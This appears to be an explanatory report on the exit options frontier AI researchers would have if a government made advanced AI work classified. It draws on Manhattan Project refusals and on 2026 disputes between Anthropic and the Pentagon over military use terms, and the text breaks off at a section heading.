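# Where frontier AI researchers could go if they refused a classified national project

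## What a classified AI project would ask of researchers, and what refusal would mean

A classified national AI project would be a secret, government-directed programme to build the most advanced AI, staffed by people with security clearances. A clearance is government permission to see classified information, given after a background investigation. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs. At present, private companies do most of the work on advanced AI. A few frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can train models at or near the state of the art, and their researchers can quit, move and change employers much as other professionals do. If a government made this work secret, some of these researchers would probably refuse to join. They could instead work for a company that stayed commercial, join a lab abroad,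 take a university post or retire on their savings, and each option would involve different sacrifices in money, work and freedom.

### Where the idea comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the idea in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) project by 2027 or 2028. AGI means systems that match people at all mental work, and he expected superintelligence, systems much smarter than any human, to follow shortly after. He argued that such a technology would decide the military balance between states, that no startup could keep it from Chinese spies, and that the government would never let a chief executive command such a weapon. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration or the discovery that China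 had infiltrated the labs. Congress would then appropriate trillions for chips and power, the labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a core team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location.

Aschenbrenner's forecast did not depend on formal nationalisation. He thought the labs might end up working with the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or might enter a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He was more confident about how working life would change. He expected "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a sensitive compartmented information facility, a closed workspace for secret material) and "reduced freedom to leave", though he named no law that would restrict leaving.

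In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the Commission's first recommendation, and the essay *questions unasked and unanswered* reproduces it. The Washington Times (2024) reported it as a return to the crash programme of the Second World War, but the concrete measures were more modest. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the Commission wanted multiyear contracting authority for deals with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for AI programmes. DX is the higher of two priority grades for defence orders, and a supplier must fill a DX order ahead of its other business. These measures are ways of buying from companies and would not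 by themselves move anyone to a remote government site.

The main objection to Aschenbrenner starts roughly from that gap between the name and the measures. Critics expect government control to arrive gradually, through contracts and regulation, and think there may never be a Project at all. Washington can attach security conditions to contracts, license large training runs, station officials inside the labs or demand seats on their boards. Each step would be far easier than a takeover. The frontier labs belong to, or depend on, some of the largest companies in the world, whose shareholders would fight a takeover in court, and many American policymakers credit private competition for the country's lead. Critics also argue from history that armies depend on electricity, steel and computers without owning those industries. On this account, most weapons combine an open industrial base with a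 few secret steps at the end, and the atomic bomb was an outlier.

Others have criticised the Manhattan Project analogy itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze notes that the White House has tied its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. He finds the comparison unhelpful because a technocratic state built the bomb, while the leading figures today are businessmen with large conflicts of interest (*الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times column).

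The best answer to the electricity argument is that frontier AI has choke points, including giant computing clusters and methods that researchers carry in their heads. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which argues for preparing a secure national effort, claims that one expert can pass another an algorithmic secret worth billions of dollars in a ten-minute conversation. If that is roughly right, a security agency would care a good deal about who leaves and where they go, whatever form control took. Some people still call for outright public ownership. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for it on the ground that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs.

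The gradual route is awkward for researchers because there is no single day on which to refuse. A clearance requirement might apply first to one team, then to a building, then to every promotion worth having.

### Three forms

The value of each exit option depends on how much frontier work survives outside the secret programme. Three cases cover most of the range.

In form A, one or more firms do classified work and others stay commercial. The Commission's package of contracts and priority ratings fits this form, as do the early stages of gradual control. A researcher who objects can move to a rival, or perhaps to an unclassified team in the same company.

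In form B, Aschenbrenner's main scenario, the government merges the leading labs into one project. Smaller firms, universities and foreign labs carry on, but the best-equipped employers become a single employer with one set of security rules. Researchers who move abroad may still end up in a country that is part of the project, since Aschenbrenner wanted to include allies such as Britain (for DeepMind), Japan and South Korea.

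In form C, the government also blocks private frontier training. It could pass a law that bans or licenses training runs above a certain size, or it could take the computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the second option might work under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President steer private industry for national defence. The President would order companies to accept the project's contracts, then use a second power in the Act to control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities that the project needed. If enough chips and data centres were committed to the government, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if no law forbade it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from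 Congress or the courts. Aschenbrenner's project partly resembles form C, since he wanted it to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips on which labs train their models).

### What joining involves

Researchers would first need a security clearance. Applicants complete a long questionnaire about past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, finances, drug use and any criminal record, and investigators check the answers. Harris and Harris think this process is too slow and too shallow for a classified AI project. They describe asking detailed questions about where family members live, collecting full travel histories, continuously monitoring communications, and reviewing employees' personal phones and laptops. They concede that such measures slow research and frustrate researchers.

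Citizenship is the next hurdle, and a high one for this workforce. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves ordinary eligibility for classified access for US citizens. An agency may grant a foreigner with special expertise a Limited Access Authorization for a specific programme. But the order limits that access to information the government could release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Harris and Harris want to expand these authorisations aggressively because so many of the best researchers come from abroad. Under the present rule, expansion would help Canadians much more than Chinese citizens, who, they report, make up a large share of frontier researchers.

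Researchers could not bring personal phones into a SCIF, and classified networks are separate from the public internet. Harris and Harris note that frontier researchers rely heavily on open-source software, which staff in a secure facility could not simply download. They recommend constructing new buildings far from any city, because a foreign intelligence service can hide listening equipment amid the activity of a dense district.

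The duty of secrecy continues after the job ends. Before seeing classified information, a cleared person signs a nondisclosure agreement, normally the government's Standard Form 312, which binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. Intelligence programmes commonly also require people to submit their writings for government review before publication, and courts have enforced such promises against former officials. A researcher who turns the project down at the start has signed nothing with the government and is bound only by the old employer's contract and the general law, while one who joins and leaves after a year is still bound by the secrecy agreement.

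### Refusing and being ineligible

Some researchers would stay out of the project by choice. Others would be denied a clearance, or would not apply because they expected to be denied: foreign citizens, people with close family in China, and people with debts or a history of drug use. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely review the merits of a denial.

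Researchers who refuse and those who are ineligible may have the same skills and apply for the same jobs, but those who refuse can usually reconsider. Ineligible researchers don't have that option, and those who are foreigners on work visas may have only weeks to find a new sponsor. The government may also have different interests in the two groups. Harris and Harris write that a project must decide what to do with researchers who "don't pass the security bar", and that "executive authorities and other tools" could help; the passage that follows is blacked out in the public version. They also want an executive order that would let labs dismiss staff based on the new background checks without being sued for wrongful termination. So labs could dismiss researchers who were willing to join the project.

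### What the law can compel

Most American employment is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time, for almost any reason. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, states the rule in its Labor Code. A researcher can therefore resign on learning that the team's work is about to become classified. One who stays but declines to seek a clearance has little protection against dismissal unless a contract provides it.

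The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 reinforces the at-will rule by banning slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a state law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. An employer may sue for money when an employee breaks a contract, but the state may not use prison to keep that person at work. The main exception is military conscription, which the Court upheld in 1918. Congress passed a law for drafting doctors in 1950, so there is precedent for drafting specialists. But the general authority to induct people lapsed in 1973, and a draft of AI researchers would need a new act of Congress. It is unclear whether judges would accept conscription into what was in substance a civilian laboratory.

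The Defense Production Act is the tool people mention most often in this context. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general-purpose instrument of economic intervention. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, reported that it came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. The Act's central clause lets the President require that defence "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)" take priority over other business. A lab could therefore have to accept a government order, and its managers could assign staff to fill it. The staff could still resign, because the priority power does not oblige a company's employees to stay.

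"Reduced freedom to leave" would therefore have to come from conditions attached to the job: secrecy duties, rules on reporting foreign travel, limits on the next employer, and shares that employees forfeit if they leave early. None of these forces anyone to work, but together they could make quitting expensive and make it hard for people who leave to use what they know.

### Would they go?

Aschenbrenner expected his colleagues to join the project. He called it "our duty to serve the free world" and imagined the same small San Francisco circle working in the desert, in less comfort but otherwise much as before. His argument is social as well as moral, since people tend to follow the colleagues they most want to work with. Harris and Harris add ambition as a motive, writing that many frontier researchers regard their work as a calling and that they "suspect many of the best" would accept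 isolation and surveillance rather than be left behind. Researchers whose work needs the largest computing cluster in the country will also find it hard to refuse a project that has the only one.

Some of the reasons to expect many departures come from the same authors. Harris and Harris grant that people used to life in San Francisco may not want to work at a remote site under close watch, and they describe a deep aversion in most labs to serious security of any kind. Situational Awareness makes a similar admission about comfort and pay. Some researchers would object to building weapons at all, and others to working where they could neither publish nor explain themselves to their families. The project's design might change a few of these decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel in which a stand-in argues the case so that the objector stays anonymous. This would give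 worried staff something to try before resigning.

Neither prediction has much evidence behind it. Aschenbrenner was writing as someone who expected to be asked to join, and Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than a hundred specialists, offer their view of the best researchers as a suspicion. Both forecasts could also be right, since a project could fill a core team of a few hundred while many more people at the same labs declined, failed the vetting or never received an offer. The form of the project would probably affect the proportions more than anyone's sense of duty. Under form A, a refuser might give up little more than a place on one team, which plenty of people could accept, but under form C they would have to give up frontier research.

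## Scientists who refused or left secret weapons programmes

Forecasts about who would join a classified AI project rest mostly on the forecasters' impressions of their colleagues. The Manhattan Project provides evidence of what scientists did when they actually had to choose. From 1942 it tried to recruit almost every good nuclear physicist within reach of the American and British governments. Most agreed, a few refused at the start, and even fewer joined and then left.

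### Two refusals from abroad

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist exiled in Stockholm, had worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch how a uranium nucleus splits. When the British asked her to join the physicists they were sending to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942, while Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which cites Ruth Sime's biography, gives 1943. The later date is more likely, since Britain and the United States agreed only in August 1943 that British scientists would join the American project. Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* quotes Sime's explanation for her refusal, "a deep revulsion", and notes that Meitner had seen the wounded as an X-ray technician in the First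 World War.

The Allies could set no conditions on Meitner's refusal because Sweden was neutral and she had seen no secrets. The Jewish Women's Archive's *Lise Meitner* describes her living on a research assistant's meagre salary at a new physics institute. This hardship began when she fled Germany in 1938, before she refused, but refusing meant turning down a way out of it. She stayed in Stockholm and moved to a better post there in 1947.

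Franco Rasetti had worked closely with Enrico Fermi in Rome, and by 1943 he ran the physics department at Laval University in Quebec City. In Montreal, a group of British and refugee scientists was working on atomic energy for the war. The British had first wanted to send their researchers to the United States, but the American government refused because it feared espionage, according to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab*. In *Franco Rasetti*, Battimelli (2002) writes that the group invited Rasetti to join in early 1943, and that he declined because he disliked large, controlled enterprises and had an ethical objection to using science for destruction. In *Interview with Franco Rasetti* (Rasetti, 2002), Rasetti recalls that nobody pressured him. They asked him, he said he didn't want to, "and that was that".

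He was also able to stay in front-line physics. Working alone, he built more than sixty Geiger–Müller counters and made the first rough measurement of the lifetime of the muon, a short-lived particle found in cosmic rays. He said he chose the subject because cosmic rays are "free and everywhere". After the war three American universities offered him jobs at once, and in 1947 he went to Johns Hopkins. He had also started collecting trilobites in Quebec because he found the local insects dull, and he gradually moved from physics to palaeontology. Battimelli attributes this to temperament, since physics increasingly required large teams and Rasetti wanted work that one person could do with modest means. Rasetti later said that few decisions had given him less reason for regret than his refusal.

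### Rabi and the conditional yes

Early in 1943, Isidor Rabi turned down J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who wanted him as associate director. Rabi was already associate director of the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar. Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, quotes his main reason: "I'm very serious about this war. We could lose it with insufficient radar." Rabi's wife did not want to move, and the couple thought Los Alamos would be bad for their children. He also disliked bombing, though he admitted that he minded it less when radar helped to bomb German cities.

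Oppenheimer took the refusal well. In a letter of 26 February 1943, printed in *Letters and Recollections* (Oppenheimer, 1980), he told Rabi that he was not asking him to join, but asked him to attend a physics conference at Los Alamos in April and to use his influence to bring in Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer badly wanted. Rabi agreed to advise. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* records that he visited often as a consultant and watched the first bomb test in July 1945. A short biography, *I.I. Rabi (1898 - 1988)*, calls his freedom to come and go one of very few exceptions to the security rules. He won the Nobel Prize in 1944 and later chaired Columbia's physics department, so the refusal did not harm his career.

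It helped that his alternative was respectable, since a physicist who stayed with radar did not risk looking like a shirker. The Radiation Laboratory had more than 4,000 staff and a budget of $13 million a year, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and many there thought its work more useful than that of Los Alamos. Bacher recalled that colleagues called Los Alamos a "fool's project".

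Rabi influenced the bomb project more through the terms he set than by staying away. The Army intended to put the scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer was willing to accept a commission. At a meeting in January 1943, Rabi, Bacher and two others insisted that the laboratory remain civilian. They argued that scientists under military command would have to follow orders on technical questions too. They also wanted the laboratory to choose its security measures and the Army only to enforce them. Oppenheimer warned Washington that the "solidarity of physicists" could cost him the MIT recruits, and that people who had already accepted might reconsider.

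The government offered a compromise under which the laboratory would stay civilian during its experimental stage and adopt military ranks no earlier than January 1944. Bacher accepted the job but stipulated that his letter of acceptance was also his letter of resignation, effective on the day the Army took over. The Army never took over. This is the clearest case of a threatened refusal changing the Manhattan Project, and the physicists made the threat while the project still needed them to sign on. It changed how the laboratory was run but not its purpose.

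### How the wartime state kept people

No American law forbade a civilian scientist to resign, but the government relied on indirect controls, the harshest of which was the draft. Local draft boards could defer a man, generally for six months at a time, if his employer certified that he was necessary to war production. If he left the job, he lost the grounds for his deferment.

The case of Rossi Lomanitz, a young theorist at Berkeley, shows how the authorities could use this power. Edward Condon, the physicist who inherited his work, said in the American Institute of Physics interview *Edward Condon* that security officers distrusted Lomanitz's left-wing friends and arranged for the Army to draft him. Condon had also heard that the Army sent Lomanitz back to basic training whenever his unit was about to go overseas, but he did not know whether this was true. Lomanitz had wanted to stay and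 was forced out, but other deferred men could see from his case what losing a deferment might mean.

Job-transfer rules covered workers the draft did not reach. From 1943 the War Manpower Commission, the agency that allocated civilian labour, ran plans under which workers in essential industries needed a "statement of availability" from their old employer or the federal employment service before another employer could hire them. Those who quit without one generally had to wait sixty days. The restriction applied to the hiring firm, so nobody faced prison for quitting. In effect, much of the war economy was under a short noncompete (a term barring a departing employee from working for a rival). Britain went further and required workers in listed industries to get an official's permission before leaving.

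The project also limited what its staff could know. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the Army, wanted each person to know only their own part of the work. Seidel, in *Here's your damned organization chart*, describes how production workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the bomb's uranium and plutonium, had no idea what the product was for, so they could hardly refuse to work on a bomb. Los Alamos was more open internally, because Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly seminar for the scientific staff. Toward the end of 1944 an American intelligence mission in Europe established that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which mattered a great deal to anyone thinking of leaving. But Lamperti writes that the mission's findings did not go to the Los Alamos scientists, many of whom had joined because they feared a German bomb, although the conclusion got around.

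Los Alamos was also physically hard to leave, since it stood on a mesa behind two fences. The Army censored the mail and restricted travel, and the laboratory asked recruits to sign up more or less for the duration of the war. Rumours exaggerated the rules. Condon had heard that Groves wanted everyone to stay inside the fence until six months after the war, without even a weekend in Santa Fe, but residents did go shopping there.

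### Condon leaves after a few weeks

Condon came from Westinghouse, the electrical manufacturer, to be Oppenheimer's deputy. He resigned on 26 April 1943, about a month after starting, and Seidel gives the reason as security. Condon told Oppenheimer that compartmentalisation meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back", because the laboratory could not deal properly with the other sites.

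Decades later, Condon gave a longer list of reasons for leaving. Westinghouse wanted him back for its radar work, which he thought a surer contribution to the war. The new laboratory was short of water and power. He did not want an Army commission. There was no high school for his daughter, so she would have had to live outside the fence, and Groves was rumoured to have a rule that might have kept her parents from seeing her for years. Condon thought these reasons together had decided him, but he could no longer say which weighed most. His memory of the period was not perfect, and for twenty years he believed he had written the laboratory's introductory manual. In 1964 he obtained a declassified copy and read on its first page that he had only written up another man's lectures. The resignation letter is probably better evidence on security, though he might well have left his daughter's schooling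 out of it.

Neither account mentions any special condition on Condon's departure. He followed the ordinary secrecy rules and took no copy of the manual with him. After a few months at Westinghouse, he rejoined the Manhattan Project at Berkeley, where he led the theoretical group working on uranium separation until February 1945. Secrecy was strict there too, but his family could live in an ordinary town, and Westinghouse no longer objected because it was making the equipment. He had resigned from Los Alamos because of its rules, but he was still willing to help with the bomb.

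Condon later became director of the National Bureau of Standards, and in March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities publicly attacked him as a security risk. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, describes congressmen hounding him relentlessly. In 1954 the Navy suspended his clearance and he gave up his job in industry. Little connects this treatment to his weeks at Los Alamos, since the committee concentrated on his politics and acquaintances. But his case does show that a scientist who kept working for the government remained exposed to political attack in a way that Rasetti, who studied trilobites, did not.

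### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist at the University of Liverpool. According to *Joseph Rotblat*, an account from the US Energy Department's OSTI, the British persuaded Groves that Rotblat was too valuable to leave out of the Manhattan Project, and he reached the United States in February 1944. He believed the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one.

He explained his departure in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), and a museum reproduces a long extract as *Rotblat Account*. Over dinner in March 1944, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and losing thousands of soldiers a day. This shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for most of the year. He also saw that the work was slow even with American resources, which made a German bomb look less likely. When it became clear late in 1944 that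 Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to go home.

The head of the British mission, James Chadwick, took Rotblat's request to the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick dossier containing the accusation that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though Chadwick had approved the visits. Rotblat could disprove the rest because the agents had supplied dates and conversations that were easy to check. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Lamperti adds that Rotblat had to promise to have no further contact with his former colleagues.

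Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train between Washington and New York, and nobody ever found it. Lamperti presumes that government agents stole it, though Rotblat does not accuse them in his own account. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, although the official who first raised it had dropped it within weeks.

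The University of Liverpool took Rotblat back. He then changed fields because he had concluded that even pure research is soon put to use, and he wanted to choose how his was used. From 1950 he was professor of physics at a medical college in London, where he worked on medical applications. He also helped found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. He did very well by ordinary academic standards, but he gave up his research field and lost access to American science for two decades.

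### Was he the only one?

In *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. Lamperti agrees. The claim is hard to verify because the authorities ordered Rotblat, the one known case, to conceal his reason. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, wrote twenty-five years after the first test that he might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos to leave. He knew of nobody who had, and he regretted not leaving himself. Yet Rotblat had left that same laboratory. If Wilson could miss his departure, he could have missed others, and a quiet resignation at Chicago or Oak Ridge would have been even harder to notice.

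Rotblat's motive is also difficult to confirm. The agreed reason for his departure in 1944 was his family, and the fuller explanation appeared in print four decades later. According to the museum's biography, he left "ostensibly on grounds of conscience". His change of field and later campaigning fit his account well, so there is no strong reason to doubt it. The most defensible version of the claim is that Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience before the bombing of Hiroshima. Meitner and, by Battimelli's account, Rasetti also acted on conscience, but they never joined.

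Rotblat put more effort into explaining why the others stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought all of these were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Wilson said he stayed simply because stopping "was not in the air". Leo Szilard, who had been among the first to press for a bomb, dissented without leaving. On 17 July 1945, he and 68 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory addressed a petition to President Truman against using the weapon (Gronlund, 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*), but it did not prevent the bombings.

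### Kapitsa, who had nowhere else to go

Pyotr Kapitsa, by contrast, lived under a government that controlled every laboratory in the country. He had spent more than a decade at Cambridge when he visited home in 1934 and the Soviet authorities refused to let him leave. They built him an institute in Moscow. In August 1945 Stalin put him on the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb, headed by Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief.

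Kapitsa spent about four months on the Soviet bomb project. In letters to Stalin, he complained that Beria had no respect for scientists and compared him to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also thought that copying the American route would waste money, and he asked to leave. His letters criticise the project's management and strategy but raise no moral objection to the weapon, which makes his case closer to Condon's than to Rotblat's.

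Stalin released Kapitsa in December 1945. In August 1946 the government gave his institute to Anatoly Aleksandrov, who put it to work on the nuclear programme. Kapitsa withdrew to his country house outside Moscow, in something close to house arrest, and set up a small laboratory in the outbuildings. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb without him in August 1949. He recovered the institute in 1955, after Stalin's death and Beria's execution, and did not travel abroad again until 1965.

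The American government had treated Rotblat with suspicion and some spite, but he had a job waiting in another country. Kapitsa had nowhere else to work, because the Soviet state he had quarrelled with was the only employer. His fame probably protected him from worse treatment, and few researchers could count on that.

### Refusing together

After the war some scientists began to refuse in public. In late 1946 an engineer at Boeing asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, for a wartime report that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused and published his letter in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947. He wrote that he did not want to help bomb defenceless people and would withhold future work that might do damage in the hands of militarists. He conceded that Boeing could get the old report elsewhere with enough effort, so withholding it was only a symbolic protest. MIT kept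 him on. He was free to refuse partly because he worked in mathematics rather than on nuclear weapons. Congress had just made information on nuclear weapons Restricted Data, which is secret by law whoever produces it.

The best-known collective refusal came in West Germany on 12 April 1957, when eighteen nuclear scientists, among them Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, issued a declaration from Göttingen. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, whose government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for its army, had just described them as little more than a development of artillery. The Göttingen Eighteen replied that each such weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and that none of the signatories would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. They offered to go on working on civilian nuclear energy.

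Adenauer was annoyed, and met some of the signatories within days. None of them lost a post. But there was no German bomb project to slow down, because West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Despite the declaration, the Bundestag voted in March 1958 to equip the army for nuclear weapons, with the warheads in American custody. Germany also explored joint weapons work with France and Italy around the same time, but Charles de Gaulle ended it. The declaration helped to start a large protest movement. It may also have made a later German programme harder to staff, though this was never tested.

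The American pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's planned missile shield, was much larger. Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell started it in 1985; Gronlund, then at Cornell, was one of the organisers. Signatories promised not to seek or accept SDI money. By the organisers' count, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed by May 1986, including more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

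The boycott did not stop SDI's funding. Congress gave the programme roughly $1.4 billion for 1985 and more than $3 billion for 1987, though always less than Reagan requested. Most of this went to defence contractors and government laboratories, where few people had signed the pledge, and the office that funded universities still received more proposals than it could support. The organisers also had a political aim. The director of the university funding office had said that well-known university names helped to sell SDI to Congress, and the pledge made those names harder to use. Technical criticism, cost and the end of the Cold War probably did more to shrink SDI than the boycott.

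A professor who signed the pledge gave up only one source of grants and kept a salary, a laboratory and the right to publish. That helps to explain why thousands signed, when hardly anyone is known to have left Los Alamos over the bomb. Collective pressure can work faster on a private employer. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company did not renew the contract.

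### How much carries over to AI

These cases are too few to predict what share of AI researchers would refuse, but they are better evidence of what happens to those who do. The wartime record is fairly encouraging. Meitner, Rasetti and Rabi refused before learning the laboratory's secrets and suffered no visible penalty. Rotblat had spent most of a year inside, and officials compiled a dossier on him and restricted what he could say.

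The refusers also had good places to go, and Oppenheimer wanted some of them kept open. In May 1943 he advised Wolfgang Pauli, a leading theorist then at Princeton, to stay out of war research. Oppenheimer thought someone had to continue work in the parts of physics with no military use, and that Pauli could guide people who could not do secret work "because of legal complications". A classified AI project would leave many more people in that position, because many AI researchers are foreign citizens.

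A university might be a weaker refuge for an AI researcher than it was for Rasetti. Cosmic rays are free to study, and Rasetti could do leading work with counters he built himself, whereas training a frontier model takes a computing cluster that no individual can build. Under form A, a commercial rival could offer the kind of alternative that the radar laboratory gave Rabi. Under form C, with private frontier training blocked, a researcher's position would be more like Kapitsa's, although an American could still leave the country or change profession.

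Although the bomb project succeeded, the evidence on how easily scientists could be replaced is mixed. Oppenheimer argued both sides, depending on whom he was recruiting. To justify taking scientists from the Radiation Laboratory, he pointed out that it had flourished after an earlier member left, although people had predicted disaster. To recruit Bacher, he called him "very nearly unique". Seidel reports that Oppenheimer never managed to replace Condon and had to make do with scientists who had little administrative experience or administrators who had no scientific background. When Lomanitz went into the Army, he left some sloppy notes but had kept much of his work in his head, so Condon had to work out the theory again from scratch.

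None of this visibly delayed the bomb. The project was enormous, people left one at a time, and most of their colleagues were eager to take over their work. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred would be closer in size to early Los Alamos, which its planners first imagined as about a hundred physicists. Losing one deputy at that stage was a nuisance, but Oppenheimer was frightened enough of losing the whole MIT contingent to relay its conditions.

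Scientists who refuse can also change their minds. Bethe initially declined to work on the hydrogen bomb, but joined after the Korean War began and other physicists had found a design that looked workable. A government that failed to recruit a researcher in the first month could ask again if the international situation worsened.

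## The 2026 resignations over classified Pentagon contracts, and the firms that took the leavers

In 2026 several AI researchers resigned because their employers had agreed to supply the US military with AI for classified work. The episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of how researchers would respond to a classified national project, though they had to give up much less than the physicists who went to Los Alamos. The Pentagon wanted to run finished models on its classified networks. The people who had built the models did not need clearances or have to move, so anyone who disliked the contracts could also stay in the job and say nothing.

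### The demand for "all lawful" use

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use of their models. This was awkward for Anthropic because the armed forces and their suppliers had already built its Claude models into many of their systems. Anthropic did not object to military work in general, but Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it wanted safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it needed defence software for "all lawful purposes", without constraints.

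The word "lawful" excludes less than it seems to. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say current law already allows agencies to buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system. In practice, that would amount to mass surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of Friday 27 February, and Anthropic refused the day before. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* dates the formal determination to 3 March, four days after the announcement. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude even in work unrelated to the Pentagon,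 but he backed away from that.

The Pentagon took most of the year to replace Claude. It was still using the model to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said military users liked the newer OpenAI models better and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster.

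The Pentagon seems to have replaced a frontier supplier in about seven months, though Michael had obvious reasons to call the switch a success. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to depend on any one company's model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon would be much less vulnerable to a staff revolt at any one of them.

### Two rulings on the same record

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation violated the First Amendment. She found that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company and issued a permanent injunction.

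On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted 2-1 to uphold the second designation against Anthropic, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because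 of the company's public statements about AI safety, whereas Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same record.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending on 20 November.

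The ruling affects researchers through their employers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use FASCSA against any American supplier whose restrictions get in its way. Such a supplier would lose its defence business, but the ruling does not stop it from training models, hiring people or selling to everyone else.

### What OpenAI and Google signed

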